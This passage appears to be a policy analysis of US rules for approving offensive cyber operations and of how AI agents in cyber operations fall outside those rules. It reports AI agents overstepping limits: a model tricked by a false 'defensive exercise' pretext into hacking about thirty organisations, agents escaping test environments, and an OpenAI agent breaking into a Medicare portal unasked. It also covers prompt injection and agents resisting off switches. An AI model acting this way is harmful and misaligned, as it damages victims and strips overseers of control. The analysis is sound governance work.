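The military authorised the operation on 8 November 2016. One night that month, the operators took over the ten accounts and servers, locked out their owners and spent the next five or six hours working through other targets.

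The reviewers complained that the time needed to negotiate the objections "prevented USCYBERCOM from" doing something "as originally designed". Censors removed the words in between, so outsiders know that the delay changed the operation but not how. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* reports that the cabinet-level talks delayed some missions. Yet the reviewers also wrote that the agencies had resolved their objections in a way that kept the timing and tempo needed for the desired effect. Both statements can be true if the delay changed the plan but not its result. The second deserves some weight, since Cyber Command wanted faster approvals and had no obvious reason to play down the harm.

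Volz could not determine how long the delay lasted, but Martelle's timeline dates the formal concept of operations to 12 September, 57 days before the authorisation. If the objections came after that version, the dispute lasted less than two months. That is slow for a war, but complicated cyber operations were slow anyway. General Stephen Townsend, who led the campaign against the Islamic State, described a joint cyber and space operation to expose the group's command posts in the war zone itself. It took weeks to plan and produced results for about a week.

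The harm from the delay is also hard to estimate because nobody is sure how much the operation achieved. Cyber Command's reviewers found that it had used up the Islamic State's time and resources, and a study of English-language extremists on Twitter found that their activity dropped markedly in November and had not recovered by the following April. But the Islamic State was also losing the war on the ground, and many of its cameramen and narrators were dead. Evan Kohlmann of the security firm Flashpoint thought its output would have fallen even without a cyberattack.

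### Too few operations, and too few people who knew of them

The Pentagon already had a policy for bringing other agencies' objections before the defence secretary, but according to the reviewers it had apparently used that policy only once, for Glowing Symphony. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that the command's working methods had been "formed in theory" because it had carried out so few operations. One official said they could count a decade's worth on less than two fingers, presumably joking or leaving out the NSA's work.

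An untested approval process stays untested because officials take every operation to the highest level, and few then go ahead. In Motherboard's *How US military CYBERCOM hackers hacked Islamic State documents*, Ryan Duff, a former operations planner at Cyber Command, said he never saw an operation planned without "the entire government" weighing in.

Glowing Symphony partly broke this circle. Staff worked out how to settle objections as they went along, and by early 2020 they had written a standard procedure for checking that operations didn't conflict with other agencies' work, according to Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). The reviewers wanted faster approvals, but they also advised evaluating and testing the new methods in future operations "before considering further delegation of authority". President Trump delegated that authority 20 months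 after this advice. No public record shows how much testing had been done by then.

The government could write rules in secret, as it did with NSPD-38 and PPD-20, but secrecy limited how many people could learn from experience. On 10 December 2016, about a month after Glowing Symphony started, a general notice informed other parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies that the operation existed. The documents did not become public until 2018. History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents* (2020) calls that release the first official acknowledgement of offensive cyber operations, although Carter had told the Senate in May 2016 that he had ordered some against the Islamic State. Inside the government, the lessons spread mainly through the people who had taken part. General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force in 2016, later ran Cyber Command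 and copied the arrangement for the group that countered Russian interference in the 2018 elections.

### A force that was still being built

The rival explanation is that the rules were not very late, because the military had little usable capability to delegate until 2018. Cyber Command opened with a little over 500 headquarters posts and was supposed to have more than 900 by 2012. In 2012, General Alexander told Congress that the command was "critically short" of skilled people. Late that year, around the time Obama signed PPD-20, Carter, then deputy defence secretary, approved the command's 133 operating teams.

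The services then had to find and train people for the teams. The teams reached a basic level of readiness in October 2016, a few weeks before Glowing Symphony, according to DefenseMirror's *US Cyber Force Achieves Initial Operational Capability* (2016). The Army's teams were fully operational in September 2017, the Navy's in October and the Marines' in January 2018, according to Bertuca's *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational* (2018). The Air Force's followed in May, and President Trump signed NSPM-13 in August 2018.

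Delegated approval came 22 months after the force reached the basic level and three months after the full force was ready. Both delays are much shorter than the 21 years and five months counted from 1997. It also makes sense that approval wasn't delegated sooner, since a president can personally review a few operations and only a large force would propose many more.

However, when the force became ready depends on what counts as ready. In U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018), Nakasone said the teams had been carrying out missions while they were still forming. "Fully operational" meant that they had met staffing and training standards and passed simulated tests. General Hartman testified in 2025 that the force was still short of people, so if readiness requires full staffing, NSPM-13 came years before the force was ready.

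The lack of rules may also have slowed the force's development. In *A Lasting Defeat*, former defense secretary Ash Carter complained that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the Islamic State. When it did produce something useful, he wrote, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use. If he is right, the command lacked both tools and permission to use them, and a unit that seldom gets permission has trouble arguing for more tools.

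The larger problem with the rival explanation is that the most dangerous operations did not need 133 teams. The planned attack on Saddam's bank accounts, the attack on Iraqi phones and the sabotage at Natanz all came before the teams existed. The rival explanation accounts well for the timing of delegation, because delegation matters mainly to a large force. But it doesn't explain why the government had no rule in 2010 for a weapon that escaped, since one weapon was enough to make that rule necessary.

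### Delay as restraint

A third view is that officials moved slowly on purpose and were right to. They turned down or shelved operations they could have carried out, including the attack on Saddam's accounts. *U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed* (Sanger and Mazzetti, 2016) describes Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy led to war. The government shelved it after the nuclear deal. Former officials told Volz that an operation as large and novel as Glowing Symphony required debate between agencies. One of them said the debate was about the operation's scope, not about whether to go ahead.

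Going slowly had benefits. The government consulted some of its allies before breaking into servers on their territory, and the approval process gave the State Department a chance to prevent another accident like the one in 2008. Officials also knew more by the time they delegated authority. A general permission written in 2005 would have covered nuclear-style strikes and commando raids, because those were the operations people had in mind then.

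But a government can restrain its cyber operations without delaying the rules for them, and PPD-20 shows that a rule can itself demand restraint. The delay before PPD-20 is hard to describe as a deliberate choice. In 2009 the Pentagon was asking for a rule, and the agencies that opposed the draft were each protecting a different interest. None of them seems to have wanted delay for its own sake. The best evidence of a deliberate choice is that Obama's aides were reluctant to generalise from Stuxnet, but that reluctance concerned only one weapon.

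Restraint also had critics. Senator John McCain complained at a hearing in September 2015 that adversaries saw the American response to their hacking as "timid and ineffectual". Looser rules probably would not have discouraged them, since Chinese hackers kept breaking into American networks after the United States loosened its rules in 2018.

### Collingridge, the pacing problem and Nye

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

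The first half of Collingridge's argument fits cyber operations well. In 2005, Alexander's colleagues expected the wrong kind of operation, and the procedures in NSPD-38, written the year before, lasted only eight years. The second half fits badly because the argument suits products that companies sell to millions of people, whereas here the regulator owned the weapons. President Trump could replace the main rule with one signature in 2018. The agencies' habit of being consulted had become entrenched, and the new directive cut back that consultation.

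The "pacing problem" is the idea that technology changes fast while law changes slowly, so the gap between them keeps growing. Gary Marchant and colleagues put the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book. The Glowing Symphony planners had this problem when they cleared targets under an agreement from the previous decade. Warner writes that military doctrine also "struggled to keep pace" with the internet in the 1990s. But the pacing problem can't explain why the United States delegated approval in 2018 rather than 2014, or why Canada and Japan legislated before their agencies were openly attacking anyone. During the argument over Agent.btz, officials were able to draft a rule despite the pace of technology, but they disagreed about the draft.

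The political scientist Joseph Nye offered a more hopeful comparison in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). Governments had learned to live with nuclear weapons slowly, through experience and crises, and Nye judged that thinking about cyber conflict was about where nuclear strategy had been in 1950. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and 18 years after the first bomb. UN members agreed on their norms for cyberspace in 2015, 18 years after the 1997 delegation.

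The match is partly luck, because counting from fast16 in 2005 would give ten years. It is also inexact, because the cyber norms are voluntary while the test ban was a treaty. Approval rules don't match at all. By 1948, three years after atomic weapons were first used, the National Security Council had a policy that left the decision to use them to the president. Nye's account still fits the American record better than the other two, because the government learned mainly by doing. But learning this way depends on people knowing what happened, and secrecy made that much harder for cyber operations than for a public missile crisis.

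### What ended each delay

The Agent.btz incident started the work on standing orders for network defence. Officials had argued about such questions for years, but now they had a specific piece of software on specific computers to argue about. The 2011 order was still narrow because the agencies that had objected continued to do so. Stuxnet's exposure in 2010 may have sped up PPD-20, though Obama's review had begun the year before.

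Congress ended the dispute over covert action on its second attempt. It had the power to overrule every agency at once, which nobody in the executive branch below the president had.

New administrations replaced the main approval rule in 2012 and again in 2018, but a change of president was not enough by itself. Bush signed NSPD-38 about three and a half years into his presidency, Obama signed PPD-20 after three years and nine months, and Trump signed NSPM-13 after 19 months. By the time Trump signed, the teams were ready and Congress was rewriting the law. Current and former officials also told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony had given the administration a reason to overhaul Obama's rules. Biden's administration reviewed NSPM-13 but did not replace it.

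## What AI agents can do in cyber operations, and which rules cover them

If a shortage of trained people has been the main limit on American cyber operations since 2018, AI agents may now remove that limit. Since September 2025, agents have done work in tests and against real targets that used to take a skilled team. Officials wrote nearly all the rules in force assuming that a person would do this work.

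### When agents became capable

Any start date for agents is debatable, as it was for cyberattacks. The earliest candidate is 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between programs that found, repaired and attacked software flaws without human help. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these programs could handle only the file formats and kinds of flaw the organisers had chosen in advance. A 2016 start would resemble the 1997 start for cyberattacks, because in both years the government wanted the capability but had only part of it.

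The first known use came in September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November. It judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Claude scouted the networks, looked for flaws, exploited them and collected passwords, while people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Burak Oktenli writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the hackers had convinced the model it was running an authorised defensive exercise. Claude made mistakes but broke into several networks at once with freely available security-testing tools.

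The percentage counts tasks, so it understates what the people contributed. Choosing which thirty organisations to attack is one task among thousands, but it matters more than most.

Models improved quickly in tests from the same period. The security firm Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until the middle of 2025, and 60 per cent by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model "High" on its own scale of cyber risk for the first time. A model gets that rating if it could attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give real help with a complex, stealthy break-in.

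The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over whole simulated networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The designers had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

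Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, but a government that gets a model directly from its maker could presumably do the same.

The US Army is already putting agents to work on its own networks. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians, to build them. By October the group had "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that defends military networks, with agents in every role, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. The agents first practise in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a working environment. Humans check and retrain them, and over time let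 them work in the Army's part of the real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who runs the command, said that so far none of the agents had strayed. The Army mapped out the team in six months, though that is much less than having one ready. Cyber Command needed about five and a half years to bring its 133 human teams from approval to full readiness.

The Pentagon has had ten years to prepare, counting from DARPA's contest. Harm from agents dates from September 2025, 15 months ago, though the attackers were probably Chinese. The best start date for American use would be the day the Army first let an agent onto its live network, but the Army hasn't published that date.

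### What agents have not yet shown

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a stricter standard. In a 2026 report, summarised in the Just Security article, its researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that can run a whole campaign of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They thought such systems might be feasible before the end of the decade. Their example of such a campaign is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security-clearance files of millions of people.

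The December test covered only one network, with no active defenders. In a months-long campaign, an agent would also have to find and pay for servers, stay hidden, notice when defenders had detected it, and recover.

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point give the most detailed sceptical account. The agents in the studies they reviewed often stopped after reaching a single objective, or got distracted by a trivial fault when there was a serious one nearby. They usually needed several attempts. One leading model scored zero on a benchmark of realistic, multi-stage operations. Much of this is now out of date, because in the December results both OpenAI models completed a long attack every time.

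Their point about opponents still stands. On a network that someone is watching, an attacker may get only one attempt at a step. They also knew of no benchmark that measured the judgement military operations require, such as whether an outcome is worth the risk of being identified, or whether to use a valuable tool now and perhaps lose it. In the fuel operation, the regional commander and the intelligence analysts disagreed about this. An agent might be very good at freezing the schedules but unable to judge whether doing so is sensible.

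An opponent can also turn an agent against its owner, because a language model takes in its instructions and the text it reads as a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. A defender could leave a message on a server that orders any intruding agent to stop, or to reveal who sent it. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences against such attacks, with success rates above 90 per cent.

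Agents that fall short of the think tank's standard could still change the course of a war. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, because the operators had used up the access they had prepared. With agents to replace that access, Russia might have sustained its earlier operations.

### The weapons directive and its exception

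The Pentagon wrote its rule for autonomous weapons unusually early. When it issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, few such weapons existed apart from defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles. For most autonomous weapons, the lag is therefore negative, because the rule came before the weapons. The rule is also settled, since the 2012 text survived the changes of president in 2017 and 2021. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), survived another in 2025.

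It applies to weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, and it works in stages:

- Before formal development starts, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before any unit uses it.
- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
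- The weapon must finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before going on.
- If its makers substantially change its algorithms, its targets or the setting it works in, it goes back to the same officials.

Some weapons skip the senior review, including those that defend a base or a ship against a sudden attack under an operator's supervision.

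These rules would suit the fuel operation fairly well. An agent limited to 48 hours and one army's network would stop and ask when its search for a backup led to the server that a hospital also used.

But the directive doesn't cover the agent, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop (2023) noted when the revision came out. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had this exclusion in slightly different words. The revised directive requires two rounds of senior approval before anyone may use a drone that picks out and bombs a fuel depot, but none for an agent that picks out and disables the depot's computers. Somebody still has to approve the agent's operation.

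The text doesn't explain the exclusion. The 2012 version came out a month after President Obama signed PPD-20, so the drafters may have thought cyber operations already had their own rule. But PPD-20 dealt mainly with who approved an operation, and much less with how many decisions a program could make once running. President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018, but the 2023 version kept the exclusion.

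The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it did not cover the CIA and that the United States still had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. If the CIA used an AI agent to carry out a sabotage campaign like Stuxnet, the campaign would fall outside the directive on both grounds.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator, and it lets them decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

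### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after. The previous revision had taken more than ten years. As of early December, no updated text has appeared publicly.

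The memorandum doesn't mention offensive cyber operations. It orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by the same date, and that annex could contain the rules for offensive agents. If so, outsiders can't read those rules, just as they couldn't read NSPD-38 for years.

The memorandum's public text covers agents indirectly. Agencies must make sure that their AI systems are "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor and correct them. Agencies must also prevent companies from disabling, degrading or making major changes to a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from withdrawing a tool in the middle of a war. It also means that a company that saw an American agent misbehaving could warn the military but couldn't switch the agent off without approval, so the military would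 need its own way to shut it down.

Under the last provision, commanders and agency heads at every level remain responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The provision contains no rule for a commander whose agent wrecks a hospital in another country.

The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Biden's memorandum lasted less than 20 months, and under a strict definition it was never a settled rule.

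In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned against a hasty rewrite of the directive that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or leave less to commanders' judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters had meant the directive to adapt to new technology, and that the military has its own reasons to want weapons that work. He thought Congress could do more good by requiring in law that humans make decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy on AI to be out of date within six months.

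Rounds may be right about the details, but the cyber exclusion is one line that has gone unchanged for 14 years, and deleting it would be the quickest way to bring agents under a tested rule. But the reviews suit a missile, whose design stays the same for years. Agents change whenever their developers retrain the model, and under the existing text each substantial change would require another review by three of the Pentagon's busiest officials. A lighter review for small changes would solve this, but the rule would have to define which changes count as small.

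Other documents set priorities without saying who may decide what. President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to use AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". In September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a Pentagon strategy that stressed offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. An officer who wants to launch an agent still needs approval under NSPM-13, whose limits are secret.

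Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to appoint senior officials to oversee the advanced ones. A Senate committee went further on 10 June, when it approved a bill on AI and autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the bill as stressing human judgement while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, require reports to Congress on incidents, and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate" human judgement, a term the committee also left undefined.

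### A commander's authority and an agent's

Even if the defence secretary has signed off on the fuel operation, the lawyers agree, and the commander has authority to freeze one army's schedules, none of this controls what the agent does next. Oktenli calls this problem an authority gap, meaning the difference between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises before anyone can step in. He gives three causes.

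Speed is one obstacle to human supervision. If an agent takes 300 actions a minute and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand each one, the supervisor can check only three a minute, or one per cent. The agent takes the other 297 before anyone has looked at them, so nobody has approved them in any useful sense, even if a human is formally supervising.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Reading a list of servers, copying a password and checking which machine holds the backups are all routine. An officer who approved each step separately might never notice that together they led to the hospital's server.

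The agent's restraint is also unreliable, because an opponent can trick the agent into dropping it. The September 2025 hackers did this to Claude by falsely claiming their work was a defensive exercise, and a foreign army could try the same on an American agent.

His remedies build the commander's authority into the system. A separate mechanism that the agent can't alter or argue with would check whether each action is permitted. Before a grave action, the agent would have to wait a fixed time for approval and abandon the action if none came. How much it could do alone would depend on the target. It might gather information freely but need a person's consent for anything that could cause lasting damage.

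This design makes sense for the fuel operation. The separate mechanism would hold a list of the army's networks and block everything else, even if a message had fooled the agent. But the planners could mistakenly list an address that they should have left off. If the army and the hospital rented space on the same machine, for example, its address would look legitimate. The remedies also deal better with single actions than with sequences, so a harmful series of routine steps might still get through.

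The waiting period also has a drawback, because it slows agents to human speed for the gravest actions, which Oktenli rejects. If the commander needs the tankers stopped tonight and the officer who must consent is asleep, the tankers will not be stopped. Many people would accept this delay for an attack on a power station but not for defending against such an attack. Under his design, the officers would have to settle such cases beforehand, target by target. The agencies argued about much of this in 2009 without reaching agreement.

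His argument also has a weakness. He complains that the Pentagon never supplied a mechanism to enforce Directive 3000.09's requirement for human judgement, but that requirement doesn't apply to the autonomous cyber tools he includes in the problem.

The Army deals with the gap by limiting what agents may do at first and loosening the limits as they learn. Eubank said his command treats each agent "just like a human operator", and specifically like a beginner. Armies have always extended trust to people in much the same way, but an agent can make many mistakes at once, unlike a human beginner. The agents also work on the Army's own network, where defenders need no permission to act, so their record there won't show how they behave on someone else's network.

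Dotterrer and colleagues describe a circular problem that Cyber Command's planners would have recognised in 2016. Officials need operational experience to write good rules, but commanders won't use agents widely until they trust them, and they can't build that trust without using them. Rules of engagement and the approval of operations are also both based on the assumption that a person is reasoning about the law at the moment of action. The paper doesn't conclude that a person must always be present. A tired operator under fire also makes mistakes, and an agent might make fewer.

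### Proposals from allies and international bodies

Other governments have mostly written about autonomous weapons in general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. A November 2024 policy from Britain's defence ministry asks for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's 2021 principles on AI ask for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to a UN group on autonomous weapons. All of these documents concern weapons that hit physical targets, and none gives a cyber commander a numerical limit, a time limit or the name of an official.

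The best argument for special rules for AI agents comes from defence. Suppose hackers are sending false commands to an electrical substation. A defensive system may have to cut the substation off within milliseconds to keep the failure from spreading, which is too fast for an operator to approve. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) concludes that people have to exercise their authority beforehand, when they design the system and set its limits. That is harder with an agent than with ordinary automation, because an agent chooses among several responses instead of running one that somebody has already chosen, and one of them might cut off traffic that a neighbouring country's grid depends on.

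The paper examines three international frameworks for guidance on such cases: the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the UN's cyber norms. The G7 and OECD texts assume that a person can review a decision as it happens. The UN norms concern deliberate acts by states, but the defensive system will often belong to a private power company. The paper proposes four principles: limits on what the system may do alone, stated thresholds at which a human takes over, records that investigators can check afterwards, and arrangements between neighbouring countries.

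The second principle is the most useful here because it sets the point at which a machine must turn to a person. A government could state, for example, that an agent may block traffic on its company's own network for ten minutes by itself, but must call an engineer before affecting anyone else's. According to the paper, fully independent defensive agents are still rare, and most power companies closely limit what theirs can do. This is a good time to write such a rule because no business yet depends on agents that would break it.

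The think tank's researchers want high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents to require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, as covert action does. That would reverse the direction of American policy since 2018. They also want states to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, and to affirm that existing norms against attacking civilian infrastructure apply to agents too. They think a ban would fail because the strategic advantages are too large and earlier attempts at arms control in cyberspace achieved little.

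Their proposal includes off switches and continuous checks for tampering, but they doubt that these will be enough. A military buys such an agent because it can get past security measures and survive a defender's attempts to remove it. The same abilities might help it resist its owner. Another state would also have good reason to look for the off switch.

The most recent initiative is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims are general enough to apply to a cyber agent or a chatbot, and the G20 includes China and Russia, which other governments have accused of attacking their networks. Requiring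 governments to disclose incidents with their own military agents would be a real change, since no government has yet acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet. Members seem more likely to agree to disclose what companies do.

### Which rules bind anyone

Of these rules, only the UN Charter, the law of war and national statutes are law. Presidential memoranda and Pentagon directives are orders that bind the officials who receive them, but a later president or secretary can cancel them, and a foreign victim can't enforce them. The UN cyber norms and NATO's principles on AI are voluntary, and the Senate bill and the Manchester Compact are still proposals.

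The table sets each of them against the three questions of approval, harm and responsibility.

| Rule | Force | Who approves an agent's attack? | How much harm is too much? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter and law of war | law | no answer | clear for physical damage, disputed below it | the state, if someone can show which |
| Section 1632 (2018) | US statute | the president or defence secretary, for military operations | no answer | no answer |
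| NSPM-13 (2018) | secret order | the defence secretary, within the president's limits | limits unpublished | unpublished |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon order | excludes cyber agents | excludes cyber agents | excludes cyber agents |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | presidential order | no public answer | no public answer | commanders, for civil liberties |
| UN cyber norms (2015) | voluntary | no answer | discourage attacks on critical infrastructure | list what to consider before accusing a state |
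| NATO principles on AI (2021) | voluntary | no answer | no answer | a human, not named |
| Senate defence bill (2026) | proposed | no named official | no stated level | incident reports to Congress |
| Manchester Compact | proposed | human oversight, not yet defined | no answer yet | disclosure of incidents |

The approval column makes the rules look more complete than they are. Section 1632 and NSPM-13 apply whatever tool the team uses, including AI agents. But the official approves the operation, and neither the statute nor anything public about NSPM-13 sets how many of the decisions within it an agent may make alone. The August 2026 memorandum on private companies doesn't set this limit either for operations against criminals.

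The effects test covers harm caused by an AI agent just as it covers harm caused by any other weapon, but there is a gap in the rules on estimating that harm beforehand. An agent may choose its method minutes before using it, when the planners' damage estimate is already out of date, and no public American rule requires the agent to stop and produce a new one.

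## Who answers for an agent's act that nobody ordered

Investigators normally attribute a cyberattack to the person or agency that chose the target. When the intruder is an AI agent, they may trace the break-in to a computer, the company that owns it and even the employee who started the agent, and still find that no person chose the target. Australian officials faced such a case in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

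In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Then, early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. It also accessed three other systems, according to a Guardian story cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government said the agent had not seen any personal information.

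No Australian agency noticed that an OpenAI agent had been inside a Medicare server. On 21 July (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*), OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. Three days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the risks of such agents. Its officials didn't know that one had been inside the Medicare server five weeks earlier.

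OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon and spent several days checking that the flaw it described was real.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after phoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that nobody had told the agent to break in, and said that was what concerned the government. Five days later OpenAI apologised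 and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

Although the incident's direct effects were minor, Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" on 10 November and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plans, which include a safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 and is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

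Albanese said in September that an inquiry would look at criminal charges against OpenAI, but the company will not face criminal penalties, Bot Mutiny reports. When a journalist asked whether that was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly.

The government at first withheld the review's findings but has since published them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's notice inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked well against malicious hackers but were not designed for an incident like this. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one faulty website.

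By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report cited by The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine AI companies, but some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

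### When a state has to answer

Australia dealt with a company, but the next victim may be dealing with another state's agent. The standard text for that case is the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001), which is not a treaty, though courts and governments rely on it heavily. Under the articles a state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and that breaches one of its obligations. What counts as its own depends mainly on who acted:

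- The conduct of a state organ, such as an army or a ministry, is the state's conduct.
- The conduct of private people or firms is the state's if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the law gave them governmental powers and they were using them.
- Other private conduct is not the state's. But the state may have broken a duty of its own by failing to prevent the harm.

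**A military agent that exceeds its orders.** Suppose a military agent is freezing a foreign army's fuel schedules and also shuts down a hospital's server in a neutral country, an act its orders did not allow. The state is still responsible, because the articles cover organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Calling the shutdown an accident wouldn't help the state much, because the articles excuse a state for some events beyond its control, but not if it helped to cause them or accepted the risk.

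Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, agree that a military's agent is the state's responsibility whether or not a person chose each action. They propose treaty language to make this explicit, but they add an exception. The state would escape responsibility if the harm came from an action outside the agent's programmed limits and the agent had scored above a threshold for human control when the state deployed it. The score runs from 0 to 1. It combines how well the state understands the agent, can predict its actions, can stop it, has time to step in, and can audit it afterwards. With the weights the authors chose, the threshold is:

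threshold = 0.7 × (chance that the likeliest civilian target is civilian) + 0.28

For an agent aimed at a hospital, the chance is 1 and the threshold is 0.98. No real operation in the study comes close, and the hypothetical well-governed system falls short at 0.91. But the planners of the fuel operation were aiming at an army. If they put the chance at one in five, the threshold drops to 0.42, and Stuxnet, which scores 0.44, would pass. If the agent then strayed outside its limits onto the hospital's server, the state would owe the neutral country nothing. The paper presents its numbers as illustrative, but whatever the numbers, the exception would excuse a case that existing law already covers.

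Suppose an American security firm has approval under the August 2026 memorandum to wipe a criminal gang's server, and its agent also deletes a clinic's records. The United States would struggle to call the deletion a purely private act, because the firm acts under the government's control and legal authority.

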